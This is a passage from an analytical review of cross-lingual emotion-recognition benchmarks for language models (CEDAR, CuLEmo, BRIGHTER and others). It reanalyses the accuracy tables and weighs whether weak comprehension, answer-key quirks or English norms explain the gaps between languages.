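Twelve models have story scores in all seven languages. The other five lack official support for at least one language, usually Swahili. The next table shows average story scores for all 12 models, for the six with the highest overall averages (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and for the six with the lowest. The last row covers the ten models with picture scores in every language.

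| Average score (%) | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 12 models | 50 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 32 | 30 |
| Stories, stronger six | 56 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 43 |
| Stories, weaker six | 44 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 27 | 17 |
| Pictures, 10 models | 44 | 44 | 37 | 36 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

These averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the averages Dai and colleagues print are wrong. For half of the 12 models, the printed figure is off by at least 0.1 points. The largest error is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose printed average is 47.3 but whose individual scores average 48.5. With 400 picture items, every individual score should also be a multiple of 0.25%, but most are not. The researchers presumably excluded some answers, perhaps those that named no emotion on the list.

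On the stories, Spanish is seven points behind English and less than two points ahead of Hindi and Arabic. With 1,166 stories, a single model's score has a margin of error of about three points. Four of the 12 models did better in Hindi than in Spanish. Hindi speakers and Arabic speakers also each agreed less among themselves than Spanish speakers did, which should have lowered the scores in those two languages. The stories therefore give little sign that English and Spanish form a Western group. English is ahead of every other language, and Hindi, an Asian language like Japanese, is about level with Spanish.

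The published conclusion better fits the picture results, which put Spanish level with English and both about seven points ahead of Hindi and Arabic. Dai and colleagues also write that models consistently did worse on pictures than on stories, which is true of 12 of the 15 models that took both parts. The picture scores in Chinese and Japanese are so low that they show little understanding of any kind. A program that always answered "contentment" would get 27% in both languages, while the models averaged 30% in Chinese and 29% in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 26% in Chinese, slightly below that program.

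### Japanese and Swahili

The amount of training text does not explain the gaps. Japanese has far more of it than Swahili, yet all six of the stronger models did better in Swahili than in Japanese, by six points on average. GPT-4o did better in Swahili than in any other language except English. All six of the weaker models did worse in Swahili than in Japanese, and their Swahili average of 17% is about what a program would get by always answering "happiness".

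The overall average of 30% for Swahili therefore combines models that can hardly do the task in Swahili with models that do about as well in it as in Chinese. The low accuracy in Japanese is harder to explain. Japanese is the lowest or second-lowest language for each of the stronger models, although they have had plenty of Japanese to learn from.

The Japanese scores look even worse compared with the 28% a program would get by always answering "embarrassment". The stronger models beat that by only nine points on average, whereas they beat the best constant answer by 25 points in Swahili and 34 in English.

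### Two measures of a model's leanings

To find out which emotions models choose too often, Dai and colleagues use two measures. *Prediction propensity* compares how often a model chooses an emotion with how often that emotion is the right answer:

propensity(e) = number of times the model answers e / number of times the answer key has e

A value of 1 means that the model uses the emotion as often as the key does, and a value of 2 that it uses it twice as often. The second measure, *quadrant bias*, does something similar for the four quadrants of Russell's circle:

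bias(q) = (model's answers in quadrant q − key's labels in q) / number of stories × 100%

As an invented example, suppose the answer key for 100 stories contains "embarrassment" 30 times and "sadness" 5 times, while a model answers "embarrassment" 12 times and "sadness" 10 times. The model's propensity is 12/30 = 0.4 for embarrassment and 10/5 = 2 for sadness. CEDAR places both emotions in the unpleasant, calm quadrant, so the model's bias there is (22 − 35)/100 = −13%. Its biases in the other three quadrants must add up to +13%, because every story gets exactly one answer.

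Neither measure shows whether individual answers were right. A model could have a propensity of 1 for every emotion and still get every story wrong. Quadrant bias can also fail to reflect errors within a quadrant. If the invented model had answered "sadness" 23 times, its bias would have been zero even though 18 answers of "embarrassment" were missing.

Dai and colleagues find that models choose high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely, for both stories and pictures. On the stories, 16 of the 17 models overused amusement and 15 overused anger, while all 17 underused embarrassment and 15 underused contentment. The small model MiniCPM-V 4.5 overused amusement the most, choosing it about six times as often as it appears in the answer key. The models differ in which high-arousal emotions they overuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 10.6% too many answers in the unpleasant, high-arousal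 quadrant (anger, fear, disgust and pain), while GPT-4o gave 14.2% too many in the pleasant, high-arousal quadrant (happiness, amusement and surprise).

"High arousal" is only a rough description of this pattern. Thirteen of the 17 models overused sadness, which is a calm emotion, and ten underused fear, which is an activated one. CEDAR also counts embarrassment as calm, which is debatable because embarrassment makes people blush. Embarrassment is among the most common labels in every language, so counting it as activated would remove much of the excess of activated answers. The findings about individual emotions are more reliable because they don't depend on where each emotion is placed on the circle.

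European Americans' liking for excitement probably doesn't explain the excess, because few people anywhere want to feel angry, and CEDAR measures what people would feel rather than what they want to feel.

### Embarrassment in Japanese

In English, nearly all the models have quadrant biases close to zero. Their mix of answers resembles the mix English speakers gave, although about half of the individual answers are wrong. The biases vary much more between models in Arabic and Swahili. Japanese is the only language in which the models gave about 20% too few answers in the unpleasant, calm quadrant on the stories. That quadrant contains only embarrassment and sadness.

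The answer keys help to explain the shortfall. Japanese speakers chose one of these two emotions for 396 of the 1,166 stories (34%), and English speakers for 228 (20%). The models fell short by 20 percentage points, choosing them for only about 14% of the Japanese stories. A model that chose them as often as English speakers did would have fallen short by 14 points. English habits could therefore produce most of the gap, but something else must account for the rest.

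Part of the rest may arise because models generally underuse the label "embarrassment". A model that chose it in all seven languages as often as English speakers did would have had a propensity for embarrassment of about 0.8. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that level, and the median model was at 0.52, so most models chose the label less often than even English speakers did.

Choosing embarrassment too rarely lowers accuracy more in Japanese than in English. Suppose a model chose it half as often as it appears in the answer key in every language. The model would miss at least half of the stories labelled embarrassment, which is 14% of all stories in Japanese and 7% in English. This alone would lower its accuracy by seven more points in Japanese, even if it treated both languages the same way. The average gap between the two languages is 18 points.

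The Japanese label shown to the models and annotators, 恥ずかしさ (*hazukashisa*), also has a broader meaning than the English one. It covers shame and shyness as well as embarrassment, so Japanese speakers may have chosen it where English speakers would have wanted another word. But Spanish *vergüenza* also covers shame and embarrassment, and Spanish speakers chose it for only 187 stories, compared with 326 in Japanese. The label's broader meaning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

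Some of the difference looks cultural. In one story in Dai and colleagues' benchmark, relatives gather after months apart and the women greet each other with cheek-to-cheek kisses. The answer is "happiness" in Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, "contentment" in English, and "embarrassment" in Chinese and Japanese. Chinese speakers chose embarrassment for 248 stories, more than speakers of any other language except Japanese. The stronger models also did worst in Chinese and Japanese.

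### Happiness in Spanish

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 62% of the stories right in English but only 34% in Spanish, less than in Swahili. Poor Spanish probably doesn't explain the low score, since the model got 45% on the Spanish pictures, its second-best result on that part of the test.

The unusual balance between "happiness" and "contentment" in the Spanish answer key may explain the score. "Happiness" is the right answer for only 55 stories in Spanish, compared with 91 in English and 212 in Swahili, while "contentment" is right for 261 in Spanish and 153 in Swahili. The Spanish options were *felicidad* and *contentamiento*. The second is a bookish word, but it is related to the everyday *contento*, which means "happy" or "pleased". Spanish speakers seem to have used *contentamiento* for many ordinary good moments that Swahili speakers called *furaha*, "happiness".

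A model that prefers "happiness" to "contentment" will lose many points on such a key, and Claude chose happiness about 1.5 times as often as the keys did across all languages. The other models fit this explanation fairly well. Of the 17 models, ten chose happiness less than 1.5 times as often as the keys, and Spanish was the second- or third-best language for each of them. The other seven were above 1.5, and for five of these, including Claude and GPT-4o, Spanish ranked lower or came last.

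If this explanation is right, Claude's 34% comes mostly from a disagreement about which of two similar words to use for a pleasant feeling, and has little to do with Spanish or Latin American affective norms. A user would hardly notice the difference between the two words.

Results under the lenient scoring, which also accepts the second most common human answer, support this. The score weights each emotion equally and has a maximum of 1. Claude scored 0.63 in English, 0.58 in Japanese and 0.57 in Spanish. The gaps between English and the other two languages were very large under the strict scoring but almost disappeared here, which suggests that many of the answers marked wrong were ones that a minority of native speakers also gave. Claude's Swahili score was still much lower, at 0.36. GPT-4o's gaps persisted more, with scores of 0.76 in English and 0.59 in Japanese.

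### English norms or better English

Accuracy scores don't show why a model wrongly answers "happiness" to the Japanese story about the kisses. The model may have applied a norm it learned from English text, misread the Japanese, or recognised the awkwardness but still chosen a more common word.

If the models apply English norms to other languages, that would explain why their mix of answers fits English so well and why they choose embarrassment too rarely in Japanese. Their wrong answers in Japanese should then often match the English answer key. Dai and colleagues do not report how often this happened, although anyone with the models' answers could count it. The explanation fits less well with the results in Hindi and Arabic, where models did as well as in Spanish. It could still hold if Hindi and Arabic speakers react to these stories much as English speakers do. In Hindi, at least, the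 number of embarrassment labels (151) is close to the English number (166).

Poor language comprehension explains the weaker models' scores in Swahili well. It is a much less convincing explanation for the Japanese scores of models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, which handle Japanese fluently in other work.

Models' accuracy varies by country even when every text is in English, which suggests that understanding the language is not the only obstacle. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* gave models English accounts of emotional events, 350 from each of 15 countries, and asked them to name the emotion that the writer had reported. GPT-4o was right about 75% of the time overall, but only 62% for China and for Zambia. Mistral's accuracy fell to 46% for the most difficult countries.

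Accuracy did not consistently fall with a country's distance from the West. Models interpreted accounts from Malawi about as reliably as those from Austria and Spain, but did worse on accounts from neighbouring Zambia. Norms in Malawi and Zambia would have to differ a good deal to explain this gap. The students in one country may instead have written more detailed accounts, or the translators may have done better work for one country than for the other.

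The answer keys also cause some of the gaps, as with embarrassment and happiness. In Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study, predictors working from the models' emojis scored highest in Bangla (0.56 to 0.66), followed by English (0.52 to 0.59) and Hindi (0.38 to 0.46). Each language had its own sentences and labelling rules, so these scores don't show that the models understand feelings best in Bangla.

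English norms, weak reading comprehension and differences between the answer keys can all affect accuracy at once, to degrees that vary by language. Weak comprehension matters most in Swahili, and differences between the answer keys matter most in Spanish. In Japanese, the answer key and English norms probably both matter.

### Tests of newer models

All the models in the CEDAR study date from 2024 or 2025. No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on its stories, but related tests exist.

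The closest study, *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses 6,792 artworks, 56% of them Western, with emotion labels from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Each viewer chose one of nine answers, such as awe, sadness or contentment. In one example, Chinese-speaking viewers saw loneliness and sadness in a solitary figure looking at the moon, while English- and Arabic-speaking viewers saw contentment. The researchers asked 16 models to predict the majority emotion for each group. The prompts named the group and were written in its language, which gave the models more help than they had in CEDAR. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2026.

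| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59 | 51 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 51 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 | 39 | 38 |

All 16 models did best in English, and all but one did worst in Arabic. English therefore still leads in models newer than those Dai and colleagues tested, even when there is no story to misread or mistranslate. On CEDAR's stories and pictures, however, the models did better on average in Arabic than in Chinese, so the ranking of languages below English depends heavily on the test.

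Disagreement among the viewers doesn't explain the Arabic scores. The majority emotion received 70% of the votes for a typical artwork among Arabic speakers, 71% among English speakers and 76% among Chinese speakers, so the Chinese answers should have been the easiest to predict. They were the easiest after Chen and colleagues trained open models on part of the collection. These models scored about 76% on the remaining artworks in Chinese, 66% in English and 60% in Arabic. The English lead before this training must come largely from knowledge or assumptions already built into the models.

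Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B on CEDAR's pictures. It scored 44.5% in English, 27.75% in Arabic and 13.75% in Chinese. The Chinese score is about half the score from always answering "contentment", and much lower than the 36% that Qwen3-VL-235B, an older model from the same company, scored on the same pictures. The paper does not explain the low score, but a newer Chinese model is unlikely to be so much worse at interpreting Chinese feelings. There was probably a problem with the prompt or with how the model chose among the labels, so the result is poor evidence that models are getting worse.

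*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that all nine of the 2025 models it tested had higher average scores in Chinese than in English on items with fixed answers. Psychologists and computer scientists in China wrote the benchmark, which has the same 480 items in both languages. The tasks with fixed answers include identifying the emotion a speaker is hiding, predicting what someone will feel next, and judging how serious a psychological crisis is. GPT-5 scored 63% in Chinese and 54% in English on these items, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58% and 53%. Four of the nine models came from American companies, so the result does not simply reflect Chinese training data.

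Most of the difference came from items about hidden emotions, on which GPT-5 scored 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. In one of these items, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", and the colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. The right answer is dissatisfaction or aversion, but most models answered "grievance". Scores in the two languages were closer on the items most like CEDAR's, which ask what someone will feel. Seven of the nine models did better in Chinese on these items, and GPT-5 scored 56% in Chinese and 55% in English.

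Lv and colleagues describe the English results as "cross-lingual transfer", which suggests that they wrote the items and decided on the answers in Chinese first. If so, the English version tests whether a model reads an English dialogue as Chinese psychologists would. CEDAR's stories were written in English and then translated into the other six languages. In both benchmarks, models did best in the language in which the researchers wrote the items. This may be a coincidence, but translation can remove the small signals that made a story's answer obvious. Part of CEDAR's English lead may therefore come from translation, although translation cannot explain the English lead on works of art.

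Models' replies to upset people also differ by language. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) tested how well mostly small models validate a speaker's feelings, which means acknowledging them as understandable. The replies acknowledged feelings better, reflected them more accurately and sounded warmer in English than in Japanese. In both languages, the models were polite and were better at showing interest in the situation than at recognising the emotion.

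## Low-resource languages: not understanding the text or not knowing the norm

A model asked in Amharic how an Ethiopian would feel about a late guest may answer wrongly because it has seen too little Amharic to understand the question, or because it understands the question but lacks information about how Ethiopians feel in that situation. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures. More Amharic text of almost any kind, even football reports, could help the model understand the question. Correcting its prediction of the feeling requires information about Ethiopian life, which could just as well be in English.

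### Varying language and culture separately

Researchers can tell whether a model misunderstands the text or lacks the cultural knowledge by changing the language while keeping the culture the same, or the other way round. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with everyday facts instead of emotions in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*. For example, they asked at what age children start preschool in the United States and in China, putting each question in both English and Chinese. If a model answers the question about China correctly in English but not in Chinese, the problem is the language. If it can answer in Chinese about the United States but not about China, it lacks the fact.

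Eight models answered 500 questions for each combination of country and language. In Spanish, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 out of 100 on questions about Spain and 82 on questions about the United States, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 59 and 75. Llama evidently processed Spanish well enough to answer questions about the United States, so many of its errors on questions about Spain probably came from weaker knowledge of that country.

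On average, the models did 8.8 points better on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points better on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they did no better in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models with little or no Persian training. A local language can apparently help a model recall local facts even while making the question harder to understand. If the same is true of emotions, a drop in accuracy in the local language may understate the model's difficulty in understanding that language.

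### Ethiopia and India in CuLEmo

CuLEmo allows this comparison for emotions because Belay and colleagues asked the models the same 400 questions in English and in each country's language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named the country, with English first and the local language second. The last column gives the average for all 11 models, which date from 2024 or earlier.

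| Country | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ministral-8B | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English only) | 60 | 56 | 57 | 65 | 56 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 64 / 65 | 62 / 64 | 58 / 61 | 57 / 32 | 54 / 53 |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 55 / 48 | 56 / 56 | 48 / 54 | 61 / 6 | 49 / 39 |
| Germany (German) | 51 / 50 | 46 / 48 | 46 / 42 | 58 / 72 | 47 / 43 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 54 / 29 | 51 / 51 | 51 / 49 | 49 / 23 | 46 / 32 |
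| India (Hindi) | 40 / 40 | 41 / 41 | 40 / 36 | 39 / 19 | 37 / 33 |

GPT-4 scored 25 points lower on the Ethiopian questions when they were in Amharic. The answer key was the same for both languages, so ignorance of Ethiopian norms can't explain the drop. A bad translation can't explain it either, since Gemini did equally well in both languages and Claude scored only two points lower in Amharic.

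GPT-4 may have understood very little of the Amharic. In the Ethiopian answer key, 29.5% of the answers are "anger", so a program that always answered "anger" would have scored about the same as GPT-4. Three other models also scored 29% or 30% in Amharic. The match between these scores and the share of "anger" answers may still be a coincidence.

Some of the loss may also come from the format of the test. In the Amharic prompts, the instructions and the list of emotions were also in Amharic, so a model could understand the situation and still fail to return an acceptable label. This probably happened to Ministral-8B in Arabic. It scored 6%, well below the 17% expected from random guessing among six labels, and scored 6% again when it only had to choose between positive, negative and neutral.

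Much of GPT-4's 54% score in English probably comes from situations in which Ethiopians react roughly as people elsewhere do, so it could answer correctly without knowing the Ethiopian norm. It scored 48% on the Ethiopian questions in English even when the prompt named no country. Belay and colleagues also print its answers to seven of the questions, and on six of them it gave the same answer for all six countries, such as joy at a place in medical school and guilt at not tipping a waiter. Better Amharic could bring GPT-4 up to its English level, but it would still get 46% of the questions wrong.

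GPT-4 scored 40% for India in both English and Hindi, and Gemini scored 41% in both, so language is not the main obstacle there. In English, both models scored much higher for every other country, except for Gemini's score for Germany. The models may know little about Indian norms, or the Indian answer key may be unusual or unreliable.

The key does look unusual, since India's and Germany's answers agree less than those of any other two countries. Most of the Indian answers are probably unpleasant emotions, since even the weak model Llama 3.2 3B scored 60% for India when it only had to choose between positive, negative and neutral. On the same task it scored 20% for Germany, where most answers are neutral. GPT-4's score for India rose to 58% in English and 62% in Hindi on this easier task. Part of the models' difficulty may therefore be telling which unpleasant emotion Indians would feel,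 such as guilt or anger.

The Indian majority chose "neutral" for parents arranging a marriage without asking, while GPT-4 predicted anger. The model may well have missed a norm here. But the Indian majority also chose "neutral" for someone insulting another person's religion, which is harder to believe of a country where such insults have led to riots. Choosing annotators by location also doesn't ensure that they know Hindi well, because many people in India have a different first language. The 40% is therefore weak evidence of how much the models know about India.

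### Recognising emotion in ordinary text

In a simpler test, a model identifies the emotions a writer seems to express in a post or headline. This takes some cultural knowledge, for irony and idioms, but much less than predicting how someone would feel about a gift accepted with one hand. Poor results are therefore stronger evidence that the model has trouble with the language.

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, choosing as many as applied or none. The researchers tested five open models, giving each eight worked examples, and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

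*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest that used the same data and had more than 700 participants. Contestants could train their systems on thousands of labelled texts in most of the languages. The most successful team combined several large models and trained two of them further. The table compares the best of the five open models with the best contest system in each language.

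| Language | Source of the texts | Best open model | Best contest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 80 | 93 |
| Latin American Spanish | Social media | 73 | 85 |
| English | Social media | 66 | 82 |
| Hausa | News and social media | 52 | 75 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 40 | 55 |
| Swahili | News and social media | 33 | 39 |
| Yoruba | News | 27 | 46 |
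| Emakhuwa | News and social media | 20 | 33 |

The gap between Yoruba and English is large, but the texts differ as well as the languages. The Yoruba texts are all news, while annotators wrote the Hindi sentences to express emotion on a given topic, which helps explain why models do better in Hindi than in English. Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*, found that 65% of the Yoruba texts and 72% of the Zulu texts express none of the six emotions. They suspect that news headlines are the reason. Xhosa is closely related to Zulu and its texts came from the same kind of source, but only 25% of them express none of the six emotions. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

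A model's F1 score is lower when an emotion is rarer, even if the model is equally good at spotting it. Suppose a model spots 80% of angry texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 texts are angry, it finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 35 others, for an F1 of 83. If only 30 are angry, it finds 24 and wrongly flags about 48 others, for an F1 of 47. Some of the gap between Yoruba and English could therefore remain even if a model understood both languages perfectly.

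Emakhuwa, a Bantu language of Mozambique, allows a much cleaner comparison. The researchers translated the Mozambican Portuguese texts into Emakhuwa, so the two datasets have nearly the same content and describe the same country. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40 in Portuguese and 20 in Emakhuwa. Scores for three of the other four models also fell by nearly half, and the fifth did badly in both languages. The contest systems' scores fell too, from 55 to 33. Unfamiliarity with Emakhuwa is the most likely cause, though translation can also weaken the emotion in a text.

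The Swahili results suggest that a low score isn't always due to the language. The best contest system scored only 39 in Swahili with 3,307 training texts, while Hausa systems reached 75 with fewer. On CEDAR, strong models did better in Swahili than in Japanese. The low Swahili score in BRIGHTER may therefore have more to do with the dataset's texts and its labels, which only three annotators provided, than with a general inability to read Swahili.

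Muhammad and colleagues also found that models generally recognised emotions better when the instructions were in English than when they were in the language of the text, especially for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. Models can therefore have trouble following instructions in a language even when they understand some of the text. The same problem may partly explain the Amharic losses in CuLEmo.

### Models that find no emotion

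A model that can't follow a text may report that it contains no emotion. In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) ran two older open models on nine of the BRIGHTER languages. They asked for three answers per text and kept each emotion that appeared in at least two. Without further training, Qwen2.5-14B found no emotion in about 97% of the Emakhuwa texts and 86% of the Zulu ones, and it scored 2 in Emakhuwa and 14 in Zulu.

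Human annotators found no emotion in only 56% of the Emakhuwa texts, so the model's result suggests that it could hardly read the language. In Zulu, the share of texts in which the model found no emotion was closer to the human figure of 72%. Training three specialised versions of the model on labelled texts raised the scores to 19 in Emakhuwa and 27 in Zulu. The Zulu score roughly doubled even though the training data contained no Zulu, so the model probably already understood some Zulu but had applied too strict a threshold for naming an emotion.

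*Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (Belay, Gete and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in GPT-4.1 mini. The model often tried to translate the text into English first, despite instructions not to, and then answered that there was no emotion. This happened especially with Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. The dataset has between 5,600 and 6,200 social media posts and news texts in each of Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The researchers asked the models about one emotion at a time because models given the whole list tend to choose too many.

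None of the large models scored as high as 50 in any of the four languages. GPT-4.1 mini did best, scoring 47 in Amharic, 44 in Oromo, 45 in Somali and 35 in Tigrinya without worked examples. Five examples helped slightly in Oromo and Somali and hurt slightly in Amharic and Tigrinya. Script alone can't explain these results, since Amharic and Tigrinya share a script but have the highest and lowest scores.

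AfroXLMR-Social, a much smaller model with extra training on African social media and news, scored 71 in Amharic and between 55 and 61 in the other three languages. Amharic posts therefore contain enough clues for a program to recognise most of the emotions that Amharic speakers see in them. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it was trained on thousands of labelled texts from the same dataset. Those texts showed how readily the annotators marked anger or joy, while GPT-4.1 mini had at most five examples from which to infer this.

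A count of GPT-4.1 mini's errors shows that, when given five examples, it named most emotions more often than the annotators had, with disgust as the main exception. Belay and colleagues do not explain how this fits with its frequent answers of "no emotion". The model may have defaulted to that answer on some texts and found too many emotions in others, or the examples may have made it more likely to name emotions.

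### Amount of text and performance

Models have trouble with many African languages partly because they have so little text to learn from. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (October 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages used for training. On seven language tasks, none of them about emotion, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. The older open model Gemma 2 27B also averaged 81 in English but only 44 in the African languages, so stronger models can have a much smaller gap.

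Azime and colleagues also compared the amount of web text in each of the 14 languages with GPT-4o's performance relative to English. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.85 for identifying a text's topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili has the most web text of the 14 and came first on both tasks, while Wolof has little and did badly. The researchers urge caution because the comparison covers only 14 languages.

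The amount of text available in a language roughly predicts how well a model reads it, but performance also depends on the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified topics about as well in Amharic as in English but did much worse at translation, which the researchers think may be due to how models split up the Amharic script. Zulu was also close to English on topic identification, although its emotion scores in BRIGHTER are among the lowest. A few familiar words can show that a text is about sport, but they may not show whether the writer is pleased with the result.

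These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, even in the studies from 2026. The leading models of late 2026 may read Amharic or Yoruba considerably better, but their results on BRIGHTER and the Ethiopian dataset do not seem to have appeared yet.

### Misjudged norms in fluent English

In an early study, *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?*, Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's knowledge of emotional norms among speakers of Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and neighbouring countries. They wrote the prompts in English, so the model should have had little trouble understanding the questions. They told it that it lived in Northern Nigeria and asked how it would feel in 37 situations. About half of the questions came from earlier work by Havaldar and colleagues, and the others drew on research about African cultures. Eighteen native Hausa speakers then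 rated how likely a Hausa person would be to give each answer.

On average, 8.2 of the 18 raters found an answer likely, 5.2 found it unlikely and the rest were undecided. ChatGPT said it would be "a bit surprised" if a student called it by its first name, but might appreciate the informality. The researchers note that Hausa people would consider this very disrespectful, even in an informal setting. More than 68% of the raters rejected ChatGPT's answer that it would be excited to eat at a restaurant instead of cooking at home. Less than 2% agreed with its answer about a young person in one's care moving out at 18, meaning that none of the 18 raters did.

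ChatGPT gave only one answer per question, and the model is now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The errors still illustrate a norm failure, because ChatGPT understood the questions and replied fluently but described the feelings that someone from a less formal society would have. More Hausa text might not have corrected this unless it described how students address their teachers or when children leave home.

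A low score on Yoruba headlines or Amharic posts is weak evidence about norms, because the model may not have understood the text well enough to apply any norm. The score therefore doesn't show that Yoruba speakers feel differently from English speakers, or that the model applied Western norms to them. A high score doesn't show that the model knows the norms either, since it can recognise anger in a Hausa post without knowing what makes Hausa people angry.

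The evidence that a model doesn't know a norm would be stronger if the model recognised plainly expressed emotion in a language but misjudged the same situations in both that language and English, on questions where native speakers agree. The results for India come closest to this. Models handle Hindi well, and the best of them do equally badly in Hindi and English on CuLEmo. Having a second group of Hindi speakers answer the same 400 questions would show whether the models or the answer key is wrong.

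## Whether the default is Western: models compared with studies of people

In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 answers Japanese prompts like an American who speaks Japanese well but doesn't know the culture. Bhattacharyya and colleagues summarize later research similarly. The *Western default* hypothesis is the general claim that models interpret emotion as people in Western countries do unless prompted to do otherwise.

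If models interpret emotion in a Western way by default, their answers should match those of Western people, and match them better than anyone else's. A low score for Japan or Ethiopia can't establish this, because a model that answered at random would also score low. Testing the hypothesis takes data from people in several countries and, ideally, a prompt that names no culture, but few studies have both.

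### GPT-4 and the majorities of six countries

CuLEmo, the set of 400 questions about tipping, guests and religious customs, comes closest to comparing models with people. For seven of the questions, Belay and colleagues print people's majority answers next to GPT-4's. The prompt for GPT-4 included "You live in" followed by the name of the country.

| Situation | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4 |
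|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You did not tip the waiter | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Someone insults someone's religion | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger |
| Someone wears black to a wedding | sadness | neutral | neutral | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| A woman wears small pants on the street | neutral | sadness | neutral | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral |
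| Someone joins a meeting ten minutes late | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger | anger (US: neutral) |
| Your parents arrange your marriage without asking | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | anger |
| You get a place at medical school | joy | joy | neutral | joy | joy | joy | joy |

GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries on every question but one, and its answers did not always match those of most Americans. It predicted anger everywhere at an insult to religion, which matched the majorities in the Emirates, Ethiopia and Mexico, but most Americans chose "neutral". Its prediction of anger at an arranged marriage matched the answers of Americans and Emiratis, and its prediction of guilt over a missing tip matched everyone's except Germans' and Emiratis'. The one question on which it gave a different answer for the United States was about a colleague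 being late. It predicted that Americans would feel nothing in particular, but most of them chose anger.

GPT-4's answers match the Mexican majority on six of the seven questions, the Indian on five, the American and Emirati on four, and the German and Ethiopian on three. The researchers picked these seven questions as illustrations, so they can't be used to rank countries. But Belay and colleagues also put all 400 questions to the models in English without naming a country, so each model's answers can be compared with the majority answers from all six countries. If the default is Western, the models should match the American and German majorities most often. The table shows the percentage of matches for five models and the average for all ten models given this test.

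| Model | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58 | 55 | 46 | 48 | 37 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 51 | 39 | 49 | 36 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52 | 40 | 37 | 49 | 36 | 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 | 51 | 39 | 48 | 39 | 59 |
| Ministral-8B | 66 | 60 | 56 | 50 | 38 | 59 |
| Average of ten models | 57 | 52 | 49 | 48 | 36 | 58 |

Belay and colleagues write that the United States, Mexico and Germany consistently score higher than the other countries. This holds for the United States and Mexico, but Germany's average is about the same as Ethiopia's. All four commercial models (the first four rows) matched Ethiopians better than they matched Germans, and matched Mexicans better than Americans by four to seven points.

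These figures don't show that GPT-4 has Mexican norms, because Mexican annotators may have agreed with one another more than Americans did, which would make their answer key easier to match. Germany's low scores mainly reflect its overwhelmingly "neutral" key. Still, the models don't clearly default to the answers of any one Western group. A Western default would explain the poor fit with India, but an unusual or unreliable Indian key would explain it equally well.

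### Asking models to be white Americans

The "neutral" label makes CuLEmo's answer keys hard to compare. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models a questionnaire that Salvador and colleagues had given to 198 white Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined doing well on a test, doing badly on one, and learning of something good or bad that had happened to friends or family. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions when discussing the situation with people close to them.

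Eight of the 12 emotions were social, four of them engaging (closeness to others, friendly feelings, guilt and shame) and four disengaging (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration). Latin Americans and white Americans both expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem, but the gap was wider among Latin Americans. Both groups also expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame, and that gap was wider among white Americans. Across all eight emotions, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, while white Americans did the reverse.

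Other research also finds that Latin Americans give more weight to emotional ties. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* found that Mexicans considered sharing another person's feelings a more important part of compassion than Americans did.

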